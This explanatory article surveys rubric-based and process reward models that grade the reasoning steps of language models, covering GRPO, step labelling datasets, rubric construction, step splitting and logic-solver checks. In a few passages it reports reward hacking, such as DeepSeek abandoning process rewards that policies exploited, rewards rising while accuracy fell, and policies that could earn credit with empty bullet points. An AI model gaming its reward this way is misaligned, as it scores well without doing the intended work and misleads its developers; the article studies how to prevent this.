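# Rubric-based reward models that grade the reasoning steps of AI systems

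## Grading answers, grading steps, and what a rubric adds

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging a piece of work. Teachers mark essays with rubrics, and AI developers now use them to mark the output of language models. If a developer uses the marks as a reward in training, the model shifts towards whatever earns high marks. Rubric-based grading of reasoning applies the criteria to the steps a model takes to reach its answer. Developers want such grades because a model can reach a correct answer through unsound reasoning, and because fields such as clinical diagnosis have no answer key for judging the reasoning.

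### How a model learns from a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model, called the policy, by scoring the responses it produces. For each prompt, the training program samples several complete responses, called rollouts, from the policy. Each rollout receives a numerical reward, and the program adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-reward rollouts more probable and low-reward ones less probable. Because the policy is given no worked solutions at this stage, the reward is the only signal of what the developer means by good work, so a great deal depends on where the reward comes from.

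An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. In school mathematics, a few lines of code can compute it by comparing the answer with a key. A process reward depends on the quality of the reasoning, which is much harder to check by program. It can come from a reward model, a second model that developers train to output a score. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to the whole solution, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. A step is a marked-off part of the solution, often a single line. A process reward can also come from a judge, a language model that grades the response according to written instructions. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, defines the rubric as the standard and the judge as the evaluator, whereas a reward model holds its standard implicitly in its parameters, where nobody can easily inspect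 or edit it.

The program still has to turn rewards into changes to the policy. A popular method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method, PPO, needs an extra model of about the policy's own size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. The result is the rollout's advantage:

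Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Suppose the policy answers a question four times and only one answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in a rollout has that rollout's advantage, so the update raises the probability of each token in the correct response and lowers the probability of each token in the wrong ones. The update also clips the change in each token's probability to discourage large jumps. If three of the four answers had been right, each correct rollout would have had an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73.

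If all four answers are right, the standard deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. Either way, a group of correct answers provides no training signal under an outcome reward, even if some of the reasoning is poor. Grading the reasoning can still provide one. For example, rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4 give advantages of +1.41, +0.47, −0.94 and −0.94.

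Only the relative position of the rewards counts, so rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, ignoring any constant added to the denominator. Noise of 0.01 in a judge's score can therefore affect the policy as much as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

### Step grading before rubrics, 2022 to 2025

The models described here are several generations old, but later work inherited their step labels, and the meaning of a "correct step" differs between datasets.

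*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Annotators read a model's solution next to a reference solution and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that was wrong or that had to be undone to reach a correct solution. Every step before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect. Each label therefore describes the solution up to that point, so correct arithmetic after a mistake still counts as incorrect.

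The dataset was small, with 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. Final-answer error was about the same under both kinds of feedback, but low reasoning error required either step feedback or a reward model that approximated it. Reward models trained only on answer labels agreed better with the human step labels than with the answer labels, though Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be a quirk of the dataset.

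OpenAI then collected step labels on a far larger scale. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023) released PRM800K, about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder set than GSM8K. Labellers were to mark a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify, and positive if it also made progress towards the solution. They were to mark any other step negative, and in the main phase they stopped labelling a solution at its first negative step.

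For example, one problem in the dataset asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The first two lines of one solution state a plan, and the labeller rated both neutral. The third line gives 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is actually 320,000, and the labeller rated it negative. The labels end there, so the model's correct factorisation of 20! later in the solution has no label.

Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM by having it pick one solution from as many as 1,860 per problem. It picked a correct solution on 78.2% of test problems, compared with 72.4% for an ORM and 69.6% for a majority vote over answers. The two reward models were trained on different data, which makes the comparison less reliable, but the PRM also did better when the researchers repeated the test with smaller models trained on identical solutions. They did not use the PRM to train a policy, so the result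 applies to selecting solutions and does not show what happens when a policy optimises against the scores.

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) generates labels automatically. It defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". To estimate this, a second model completes the solution from that step several times, eight in the main experiments, and a program counts how many completions reach the known answer. If three of the eight succeed, the soft label is 3/8 and the hard label, which requires only one success, is 1. The team trained its PRM on hard labels. Using that PRM as the reward when training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model raised its accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% using an ORM.

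This kind of label predicts whether the answer will be right, so it can be wrong about the step itself. A false step gets a 1 if the second model happens to repair it, and a sound step gets a 0 if the problem is too hard for that model. On 160 steps that Wang and colleagues labelled by hand, the hard labels were right 86% of the time with four continuations. Accuracy fell with more continuations, apparently because the extra attempts produced more lucky successes.

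Later comparisons were less favorable to the method. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) trained PRMs on three kinds of labels and tested them on ProcessBench, a benchmark for step-level grading. PRMs trained on human labels did best despite having the least data, followed by those trained on labels from a language-model judge. Those trained on labels from continuations did worst despite having the most data. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, still describes getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation as the central challenge for PRMs, and notes that continuation labels still depend on the final answer.

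DeepSeek, meanwhile, had gone back to grading outcomes. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company tried PRMs early in the development of its reasoning model R1 and dropped them. A fine-grained step is hard to define in general reasoning, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and a model-based process reward led to reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) defines reward hacking as exploiting flaws in the reward function to score highly without serving the intent behind it. A rubric helps somewhat with judging a step, because it breaks a vague question into narrower ones. It does not make steps easier to define, and a policy can exploit a rubric too.

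### What a bare step score leaves out

A PRM might give the false line about 200,000 a score of 0.04. A reader can infer from this score that something is probably wrong, but not whether the arithmetic is off, the step is irrelevant, or the step is correct but too hard to check.

The people who labelled the training data had reasons for their labels. Under the PRM800K instructions, they judged whether a step was correct, appropriate, verifiable and making progress. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends PRMs beyond mathematics, counts a step as good only if it is correct, verifiable, appropriate and insightful. Both sets of criteria are effectively rubrics, but the separate judgements are combined into one label, and the PRM learns only that label. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Linking Process to Outcome* that most PRMs assess each step in isolation and few tie the step scores firmly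 to the outcome. In their training runs with existing PRMs, rewards kept rising while accuracy fell.

Some PRMs do give reasons. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes GenPRM, a 2025 model that writes a rationale before it labels a step. The rationale helps anyone reading a single grade, but free-form rationales may not cover the same points each time, which makes it hard to count how often a policy fails in a particular way.

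Educational measurement distinguishes holistic rubrics, which give one overall score, from analytic rubrics, which score each criterion separately. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) draw on educational assessment for both levels and for a finer one, the atomic rubric, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no question. An atomic rubric is still analytic in the broad sense, since each criterion keeps its own score.

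The usual way to turn an analytic rubric into a reward is a weighted average, which *The Rules of the Game* writes as

S = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ, between 0 and 1, is the score on criterion j and wⱼ is its weight. Take the false line again, with invented criteria: the calculation is correct (weight 3), the step moves towards the answer (weight 2), the step follows from the plan (weight 1). A judge might score these 0, 1 and 1, for a total of 3/6, or 0.5. The record now shows a sensible move with a miscalculation in it, which a developer can check and count across thousands of rollouts. It also exposes an awkward choice. Half marks for a false statement may be far too generous, and a bare 0.5 would have hidden how the step came by them. Here the developer can raise the weight on correctness, or give a step nothing at all when its calculation is wrong.

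An analytic rubric adds a stated reason for the grade, which people can dispute and revise. The grade can still be wrong, because the judge can err on any criterion, and one such as "moves towards the answer" can be as hard to assess as the whole step.

Surveys disagree on where the older PRMs belong. Chen and colleagues classify both PRM800K's reward model and the continuation method as holistic grading of the process. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists the PRM800K work among rubric-conditioned reward models. The first classification fits better because, although the labellers followed written criteria, the dataset stores no scores for individual criteria.

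### Three things that go by the name of rubric reward

A rubric for a whole response has criteria about the finished product. For the common-factor problem, they might be that the answer is 40,000, that the response states it clearly, and that a student could follow the explanation. A criterion may mention reasoning, but the rollout gets one reward, which isn't tied to any particular part of the text.

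A rubric can instead describe the reasoning and still yield a single score. Its criteria might require that both factorisations are correct and that the solution takes the lower power of each shared prime. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses rubrics about reasoning to target solutions that reach a correct answer without a valid derivation. Such a rubric can catch bad reasoning that an answer key would miss, but if it returns only one number per rollout, basic GRPO spreads that number evenly over all the tokens. In the common-factor solution, the correct factorisation of 20! would become less likely along with the false line about 200,000.

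A step-level rubric applies its criteria to individual steps, so training can use a separate score for each step. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, gives all the tokens in a step the same advantage "since the rubric grades steps, not tokens", and different steps in the same rollout can receive different advantages.

All three appear in research on graded reasoning, but only the step-level rubric strictly grades steps. Grading steps instead of whole responses can change results even when the criteria stay the same. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, with identical rubric items, judge and data, once with rewards for the whole response and once with rewards for each step. The step-wise version scored 3.57 points higher with the full rubric, and between 2.86 and 4.28 points higher with one type of criterion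 at a time. This is one model in one paper, but the design isolates the effect of rewarding each step. The paper also describes how step-wise rewards can give credit for an elegant, correct argument in a solution that later goes wrong, which a single score for the whole response cannot do. Shan and Shao note that process-level methods depend on a meaningful division of the reasoning into steps. This division is easier to make in a numbered algebra solution than in a page of exploratory prose.

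## How the criteria are written

A criterion can mistakenly pass an unsound solution or fail a sound one that uses an unexpected method. Both errors are easier to see on a problem that takes only a few lines to solve.

### A rubric for one problem

A bag holds 3 red and 2 blue balls. Someone draws two balls without putting the first one back. What is the chance that the colours match?

The first ball is red with probability 3/5, and 2 of the remaining 4 balls are then red, so the chance of two reds is 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10. The chance of two blues is 2/5 × 1/4 = 1/10. The sum is 4/10, or 2/5. A rubric for this problem could have four criteria:

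1. The second draw is from 4 balls.
2. The chance of two reds is 3/10.
3. The chance of two blues is 1/10.
4. The solution adds the cases and simplifies correctly.

The rubric could also forbid treating the draws as independent, as if the first ball went back into the bag. This error gives the answer 9/25 + 4/25 = 13/25.

Criterion 4 checks only the addition, so the solver who reaches 13/25 still meets it. If it were worded "obtains 2/5", it would check the final answer, and the solver would lose another mark for a mistake that criteria 1 to 3 already cover.

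### Where criteria come from

Experts in the field are the obvious people to write the criteria. For HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations used to test models, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. Chen and colleagues, who report these figures, call expert writing prohibitively expensive. They also describe cheaper methods, in which a model drafts the criteria and experts correct them.

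*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail how people can write a rubric. Two annotators separately read an instruction and turn it into 2 to 10 yes-or-no questions. A senior reviewer merges the two lists, keeping the points the annotators agree on and removing subjective or ambiguous ones. The team then checks for contradictions and overlaps, and tries some of the rubrics on real responses. The annotators never see the responses that the rubric will grade, so they can't write criteria to suit an answer they already like. But they also have to foresee unusual methods and mistakes without any examples.

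If a dataset already has a good answer to each question, a model can turn that answer into criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI models a question and its reference answer and had them write 7 to 20 items, each of which a judge could check on its own. They made rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions this way. The reference answer keeps the model close to the facts, but it also ties the criteria to the method used in that answer. A model given the ball solution above would probably write something like criteria 1 to 4, but it would write different ones if the solution used another method.

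Some methods don't need a supplied reference answer. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), the model synthesises its own and derives the criteria from it. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses an even simpler baseline, in which the model is given only the question. It identifies the type of task, outlines what a strong answer would cover and how an answer might fail, and writes 4 to 7 criteria as questions that a judge can answer separately.

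A reference solution shows a correct path but no wrong turnings. Xie, Zhao and colleagues used both when they built the rubrics for *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, in a procedure they call contrastive rubric distillation. OpenAI's GPT-5 first writes several step-by-step solutions to a problem. A program compares the final answers with the key and sorts the solutions into correct and flawed. GPT-5 then receives the problem, the true answer and the labelled solutions, and writes a rubric of at most eight lines. Each line has one of four tags:

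- SUGGEST marks a key step of the standard solution.
- PITFALL marks a common mistake.
- BONUS marks an especially clever or efficient piece of reasoning.
- ANSWER gives the correct final answer.

Every rubric needs SUGGEST lines and an ANSWER line. GPT-5 is prompted to add a PITFALL or BONUS only if confident, to leave out criteria about formatting, and not to pad the list. The ANSWER line is not used in the step rewards because training already has a separate reward for the answer.

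One of the resulting rubrics is for an algebra problem: given x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, find xy + 1/(xy). Its three SUGGEST lines cover multiplying the equations, which gives 12 on the right; expanding the left side to xy + 2 + 1/(xy); and subtracting the 2, which leaves 10. The PITFALL is expanding the product wrongly, especially by losing the 2. The BONUS is for solving the problem without finding x and y individually.

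The full set covers 16,560 problems, with an average of 4.59 SUGGEST, 1.26 PITFALL and 0.67 BONUS lines each. The median rubric has eight lines, the most the prompt allows, so GPT-5 may have added lines to reach the limit despite the instruction. GPT-5 also wrote the flawed solutions, which is another weakness because the models being trained, Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, may make different mistakes.

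*AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) draws its criteria only from steps that correct solutions share. The method, also called AutoRubric-R1V, is for problems that combine text with an image, such as a geometry diagram. The researchers first train a 7-billion-parameter policy briefly on answers alone, then have it attempt each problem eight times. If more than three attempts reach the right answer, a larger text-only model, gpt-oss-120b, compares the correct ones, checks their calculations and writes the shared steps as criteria. The idea is that a step found in most correct solutions is probably necessary, while a step found in only one may be an accident.

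The method produced 26,144 rubrics, averaging 3.47 criteria each. Two graduate students rated a sample of 100 at 4.18 out of 5. The steps come from the policy, but a much larger model selects and words them, so Jia and colleagues' claim that the method needs neither human annotation nor a stronger teacher model is only partly true. The larger model can't see the image, so it can't directly check whether the policy read the diagram correctly.

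About a third of the 38,870 training problems got no rubric, mainly because the policy seldom solved them. The problems without rubrics are therefore probably mostly the hardest ones, where guidance on the reasoning might be most useful. A step can also be common in correct solutions without being necessary. If most of the correct solutions to the ball problem happened to use the same method, that method could become a criterion.

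Chen and colleagues list further sources, including court judgments, survey papers and libraries of known reasoning failures.

### Choices in writing them

Generic criteria, such as "the response contains correct information", only have to be written once, so experts have time to check them closely. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of these criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question. They think the fixed list missed requirements and common mistakes specific to individual questions.

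Jia and colleagues made a similar comparison for reasoning. They counted an answer as a success only if it was correct and matched the conclusion of the reasoning before it. Averaged over five benchmarks, training on answers alone scored 47.06% on this measure. Adding a judge without problem-specific criteria raised the score to 49.43%, and giving the judge the rubrics raised it to 53.24%, so more of the gain came from the rubrics than from adding the judge. The measure is a fairly weak test of reasoning, though, because a bad argument passes if it ends at the right answer.

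An atomic criterion checks one thing. Suppose criteria 2 and 3 of the ball rubric were combined into "finds the chance of each matching pair", and a solution gave the correct 3/10 for red but an incorrect 2/10 for blue. The judge would have to pass or fail both answers together. Splitting the criterion avoids this, but if all criteria count equally, it also doubles the weight of that part of the solution.

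Splitting criteria also makes the rubric longer. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that complex rubrics tend to lower agreement between model judges and people, while giving concrete examples and calling the judge separately for each criterion tend to raise it. In the paper's own experiments, rewording criteria for clarity made model judges agree more with one another but not with people, so a clearly worded criterion may still measure the wrong thing.

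Shan and Shao point out that yes-or-no checks are easy to add up but coarse, while written critiques give more detail but are hard to turn into a number. A scale that describes several levels falls between the two. A yes-or-no check seems good enough for whether a fraction equals 3/10.

A developer also has to choose between required steps and forbidden errors. Required steps tend to tie the solver to one method. Forbidden errors leave the method open, but nobody can list them all, and a solver can avoid them all by writing nothing. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with each type of item alone and with all three together, rewarding each step separately. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 71.39 with SUGGEST items, 71.97 with PITFALL items, 70.89 with BONUS items, and 72.53 with all three. Their strongest baseline trained on answers scored 67.26.

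PITFALL items did as well as SUGGEST items, which is a little surprising because a typical rubric has one PITFALL item and four or five SUGGEST items. But when the same items produced a single reward for the whole response, SUGGEST items did better, at 68.53 against 67.69. These differences are under a point and come from one model, so they give little reason to prefer either type.

Gunjal and colleagues label each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, with weights set by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They word pitfalls positively, so a response gets the 0.9 by avoiding the error. If all four ball criteria are Essential and treating the draws as independent is the one Pitfall, the maximum score is 4.9. The solver who reaches 13/25 makes that error and meets only criterion 4, so the score is 1.0/4.9, or 0.20. A blank page scores 0.9/4.9, or 0.18, because it avoids the error.

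Xie and colleagues instead give each type of item a fixed budget and divide it equally among the items of that type. The budgets are 0.8 for SUGGEST, 1.0 for BONUS and −1.0 for PITFALL. In the ball rubric, each required step is worth 0.2 and the forbidden error subtracts 1.0. A correct solution gets 0.8, a blank page gets 0, and the 13/25 solution gets 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. This scheme scores a blank page well above a serious attempt with one misconception, whereas the other scheme scores them almost equally. If a rubric has only one BONUS item, that item is worth more than all the required steps together. The method rescales these raw scores against other rollouts before training on them.

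Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weighted sums could be brittle. They got their best overall results by showing the judge the labelled criteria and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. With this method, the developer does not have to choose numerical weights, but also cannot see how the judge weighed one criterion against another.

### Accepting any valid method

Suppose the ball rubric included the criterion "counts pairs with combinations". There are 10 ways to choose 2 balls from 5. Three of them give two reds and one gives two blues, so the answer is 4/10, or 2/5. This solution meets the criterion, but the draw-by-draw solution, which is just as good, fails it. A policy trained on this criterion would learn to favor counting pairs.

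Criterion 1 can fail a correct solution that counts pairs, because that solution never mentions a second draw from 4 balls. A better reading requires the solution to account for the first ball staying out of the bag, whether by drawing from 4 balls or by counting pairs of different balls. Criteria 2 and 3 can also fail a correct solution, because a solver might find the chance that the colours differ (3/5) and subtract it from 1 without stating 3/10 or 1/10.

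The rubric therefore needs a general instruction that the judge should count a criterion as met if the solution correctly establishes what the criterion checks, even by another method. Jia and colleagues use a narrower rule. Their judge must accept mathematically equivalent formulas, but the solution has to include any calculation that a criterion requires. Under that rule, the judge would accept 4/10 in place of 2/5 but would probably reject the subtraction from 1.

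The algebra rubric from Xie and colleagues can also fail to credit a correct solution. A solver can find x and y individually, which gives xy = 5 ± 2√6. Its reciprocal is 5 ∓ 2√6, and the two add up to 10. This solution is complete but meets none of the three SUGGEST lines as written. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may omit valid methods that are rare among the sampled solutions, and they suggest using several models and human checks.

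The researchers' own quality check would not catch an item that demands a step a good solution doesn't need. Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, rated 98.0% of 51,583 items valid, and its ratings matched those of two of the researchers on 92% of a sample of 100. But it only checked whether each item was mathematically correct, relevant to the problem and correctly tagged.

### Human-written and machine-written rubrics

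Using models to write rubrics costs far less than using experts. The quality of the rubrics seems to depend heavily on the material the model is given.

The most discouraging results come from RubricBench, a set of 1,147 response pairs, each labeled with a human preference. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept difficult pairs, such as ones where the worse response is longer or better formatted, or where a correct conclusion hides faulty reasoning. Each judge chose the better response with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote from the instruction alone, and with the human rubric. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the judge agreed with the human preference.

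| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

All seven judges in the study scored 22 to 28 points higher with the human rubric than with their own. These models are no longer the newest, but the gap was almost as wide for the strongest as for the weakest. Generating more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, whereas Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two human criteria per pair.

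Zhang and colleagues also compared generated criteria with human ones. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched no human one. The paper calls the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which seems too strong, since a criterion can be reasonable even if the annotators left it out. Stronger evidence of a problem is that models more often wrote criteria that were unnecessary or extremely rigid. In one case, a user asked for Java code to convert every possible SQL query into a MongoDB one. The human rubric required the response to acknowledge that covering every case is unrealistic. The model's rubric required a specific software library that the user had never mentioned, which is much the same mistake as "counts pairs with combinations".

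Machine-written rubrics have done better in training experiments. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. Three of the runs differed only in the source of the rubrics. The policy trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. The one trained on model-written rubrics scored 35.9% if the model had seen a reference answer and 32.0% if it had not. The test also used criteria written by physicians, which gave the physicians' rubrics an advantage, but the rubrics written with a reference answer still matched them. *Compute as Teacher* also reports that its rubrics did about as well as physicians' rubrics on two of three models.

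The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. RubricBench tests for the right verdict on pairs chosen to mislead, while a training reward may be useful if it ranks ordinary rollouts roughly correctly across thousands of prompts. *RubricRAG* (2026) instead measured similarity to expert rubrics, and found that models given only the question reproduced little of the experts' detail. Showing the models expert rubrics for similar questions increased the overlap, but *RubricRAG* cautions that closer wording need not mean closer meaning. *Rubricon* (2026) avoids this problem by testing whether a generated rubric ranks responses in the same order as the expert's.

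The other difference is that the models in RubricBench had no reference answer. Mathematics is easier in this respect, because the rubric writer usually has an answer key and can collect correct solutions. These help the writer get the facts right, as in criteria 2 and 3 of the ball rubric, but they don't show which steps a good solution could leave out. None of these comparisons involved grading individual steps, where an unnecessary criterion could directly penalise sound reasoning.

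## How a response is split into steps and scored

A judge can grade a step only after its start and end are marked. *TRACES* (2026), which tags reasoning steps to stop long responses early, notes that researchers have no agreed definition of a step.

### Marking the steps

The simplest method is to make the policy mark its own steps. The training prompt in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* tells the policy to start each step with a numbered heading, which a program then finds. The policy almost always followed this format. Without this instruction, average accuracy fell from 72.53 to 67.85, about the same as the accuracy from training on answers alone, because the judge's grades could no longer be matched to steps.

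The policy places the headings itself, so it can put several operations under one heading, and one grade then covers all of them. It can also leave headings out. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) searches for several spellings of the marker, but a response without a valid one gets no process reward, however good its reasoning is. Rewarding the markers themselves is also risky. *CLR-voyance* (2026), which trains models to support decisions about hospital patients, has an optional reward that counts step markers, including bullet points and transition words. This reward reaches its maximum at three markers, so a policy could earn all of it with three empty bullets.

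Splitting a response at line breaks does not require the policy to mark its own steps, and *PDCR* (2026) describes simple rules of this kind as the more common choice. But models also start new lines for other reasons, such as to display an equation. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) reports that splitting at double line breaks makes the steps less coherent and, in long reasoning, produces so many that they are burdensome to label. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), PRMs sometimes penalise a valid partial step only because the response was split at an awkward point. The survey describes code as especially difficult because its lines are nested and depend on one another.

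*ATTNPO* (2026) mostly starts a new step at a blank line followed by a phrase such as "First" or "Therefore", and merges very short fragments. It also starts a new step at "Wait", even without a blank line, because the word often means that the model is rechecking something. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) splits the response at the first line break after a roughly fixed number of tokens. This limits the number of steps but ignores their content.

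A language model can also divide the text by meaning. *StepWiser* (2025) requires each chunk to have one purpose, so a new chunk begins when the solver moves on, for example from solving for a variable to verifying the answer. *StepWiser* and *Beyond the First Error* both use text divided this way in an extra round of training that teaches a model to mark its own steps.

Steps are easier to separate when an agent searches the web or runs code, because the log records each tool call separately. A rubric can then include criteria for individual actions, such as whether a search was specific enough. *ARBOR* (2026) derives such criteria for search agents by comparing higher-scoring and lower-scoring attempts at the same question. But a tool call doesn't always match one step of reasoning. An agent can reason for a page before one search, or run five similar searches on one idea. The value of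 a search may also only become clear several calls later.

Splitting a response at sensible points may not be enough to make its step scores useful for training. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried splitting responses at sentences, line breaks and explicit tags, and scored the steps with a language-model judge, with rules that checked intermediate values, and with measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these methods gave a useful training signal on either of the two datasets, at any of the three model sizes. Even the plausible rewards worked for only one kind of task, so scoring the steps seems to have been the main difficulty.

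### Attaching a criterion to a step

Xie and colleagues use a judge that reads the problem, the rubric and the whole solution. For each criterion, the judge reports whether the solution satisfies it and gives the number of the step it concerns. A step number of 0 means the criterion spans the whole solution, and −1 means no step is relevant. When the judge and the researchers both named a step, they chose the same one 80.7% of the time. Some disagreement is understandable. For example, if a solver says in step 1 that 4 balls remain and uses that fact in step 2, the criterion about the second draw could reasonably go with either step.

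An omitted step is harder to deal with. Suppose a solver correctly finds the chance of two reds, 3/10, and then writes "so the chance of a match is 2/5". The solution fails the criterion about two blues, but contains no blue calculation for the judge to mark down. Under the scheme used by Xie and colleagues, the solver doesn't get the 0.2 that the missing step was worth, but nothing is subtracted from the raw score, and the loss isn't assigned to any particular part of the text.

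*Genesis* (2026), a method for reasoning about images, starts from a reference solution instead. It tries to match each reference step to a step in the response, gives unmatched reference steps zero, and averages the results into a completeness score. Omitting a step therefore lowers the score, even if the response used a valid method that didn't need it. *Genesis* also scores separately whether each step follows from what came before. This second score should catch the jump from 3/10 to 2/5, because the response includes the sentence that makes the jump.

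### What counts as a correct step

Suppose another solver slips early in the ball problem:

1. After the first draw, 4 balls remain.
2. The chance of two reds is 3/5 × 2/4 = 5/20, or 1/4.
3. The chance of two blues is 2/5 × 1/4 = 1/10.
4. The chance of a match is 1/4 + 1/10 = 7/20.

The only mistake is multiplying 3 by 2 and getting 5. The number of correct steps depends on what the judge has to decide.

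| Step | Is the claim true? | Does it follow from the problem and earlier steps? | Is the solution free of errors so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | No | Yes | No |
| Correct steps | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Uesato and colleagues used the convention in the last column, and Lightman and colleagues' labellers would have stopped at step 2. School examiners often use the convention in the middle column, known as "error carried forward". Xie and colleagues also use it when checking the quality of reasoning, prompting the judge to assume the previous steps are correct.

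The choice of convention affects how many steps are rated correct. When Xie and colleagues checked 1,000 solutions with that prompt, the judge rated 49.9% of the steps in wrong-answer solutions as correct. Some of these steps, like step 4, presumably did sound arithmetic on a wrong number and would have failed under either of the other conventions. In 18 solutions, the final answer was wrong but the judge found no incorrect step, so it probably missed some errors.

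Failing every step after the first error makes sense for a proof, where a later line may depend on a false one. It suits recent reasoning models less well, because they often make a mistake and then go back to correct it. *Beyond the First Error* is designed for this kind of reasoning and also labels the steps after the first error.

### Checking steps with a logic solver

In formal logic, a program can settle whether a step follows. Z3 is a solver that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. To test a step c against premises S, a program gives Z3 the premises and the negation of the step. If these can't all be true, the step follows:

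S ⊨ c exactly when S ∪ {¬c} is unsatisfiable

*Rubric as Reward* uses this test as one of five criteria in a rubric for logic problems. Programs can check three of them: whether the answer is correct, whether the steps are valid according to Z3, and whether the format is right. The other two, whether the response uses the premises and whether the reasoning is complete, need judgement. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, under five different rewards and tested it on 166 hard problems. Rewarding the checkable criteria separately gave the highest accuracy, 51.8%, which was 6.6 points above the baseline. That difference is about 11 problems, so it is weak evidence for the exact ranking of the rewards. Training also raised scores on the checkable criteria but lowered them on the other two.

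*Logic-Verified GRPO* trained the same model with a reward for each step that Z3 accepted. The clearest gain was on problems whose conclusion the premises neither prove nor disprove. The model recognised 55.6% of these, compared with 41.7% before training and 38.9% after training on answers alone. These percentages match 20, 15 and 14 out of 36, so the test may have included only 36 such problems.

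A valid step can also be useless. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, have the policy write each step twice, once in ordinary language and once as a formula for Z3. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal finish a race without ties, and the clues are that Ann beat Ben and Cal came last. Z3 would sort possible steps as follows:

- "Ann came first" is valid, because it follows from the clues and the rules of the puzzle.
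- "Only one person came first" is tautological, because it follows from the rules alone.
- "Ann came third" is contradictory.
- "Cal came last" is valid but merely repeats a clue.

A valid step is novel if it isn't tautological, doesn't repeat a clue, and doesn't already follow from the earlier steps and the rules. For example, if a response has already deduced that Ann came first and that Ben didn't come third, "Ben came second" follows from those steps, so it gets no credit for novelty even though it completes the solution. Z3 doesn't check the plain-language explanation, so a true step with a bad reason still counts as valid.

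The process part of the reward is 0.40 × novelty + 0.30 × consistency with the final answer − 0.15 × contradictions, and a wrong answer halves it. Correct answers and proper formatting earn a separate reward. The solver grades the steps, but the policy receives a single total reward for the whole response.

Using this reward, Qwen3-8B solved 77.85% of 700 logic-grid puzzles, compared with 70.85% for the better of two versions trained on outcomes. Without the novelty term, three of the four models did worse on these puzzles than their best outcome-trained version. One of them, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, fell from 73.71% to 61.42%. Its successful solutions also grew from an average of 22 steps to 35, although Z3 accepted 98% of the steps it could parse.

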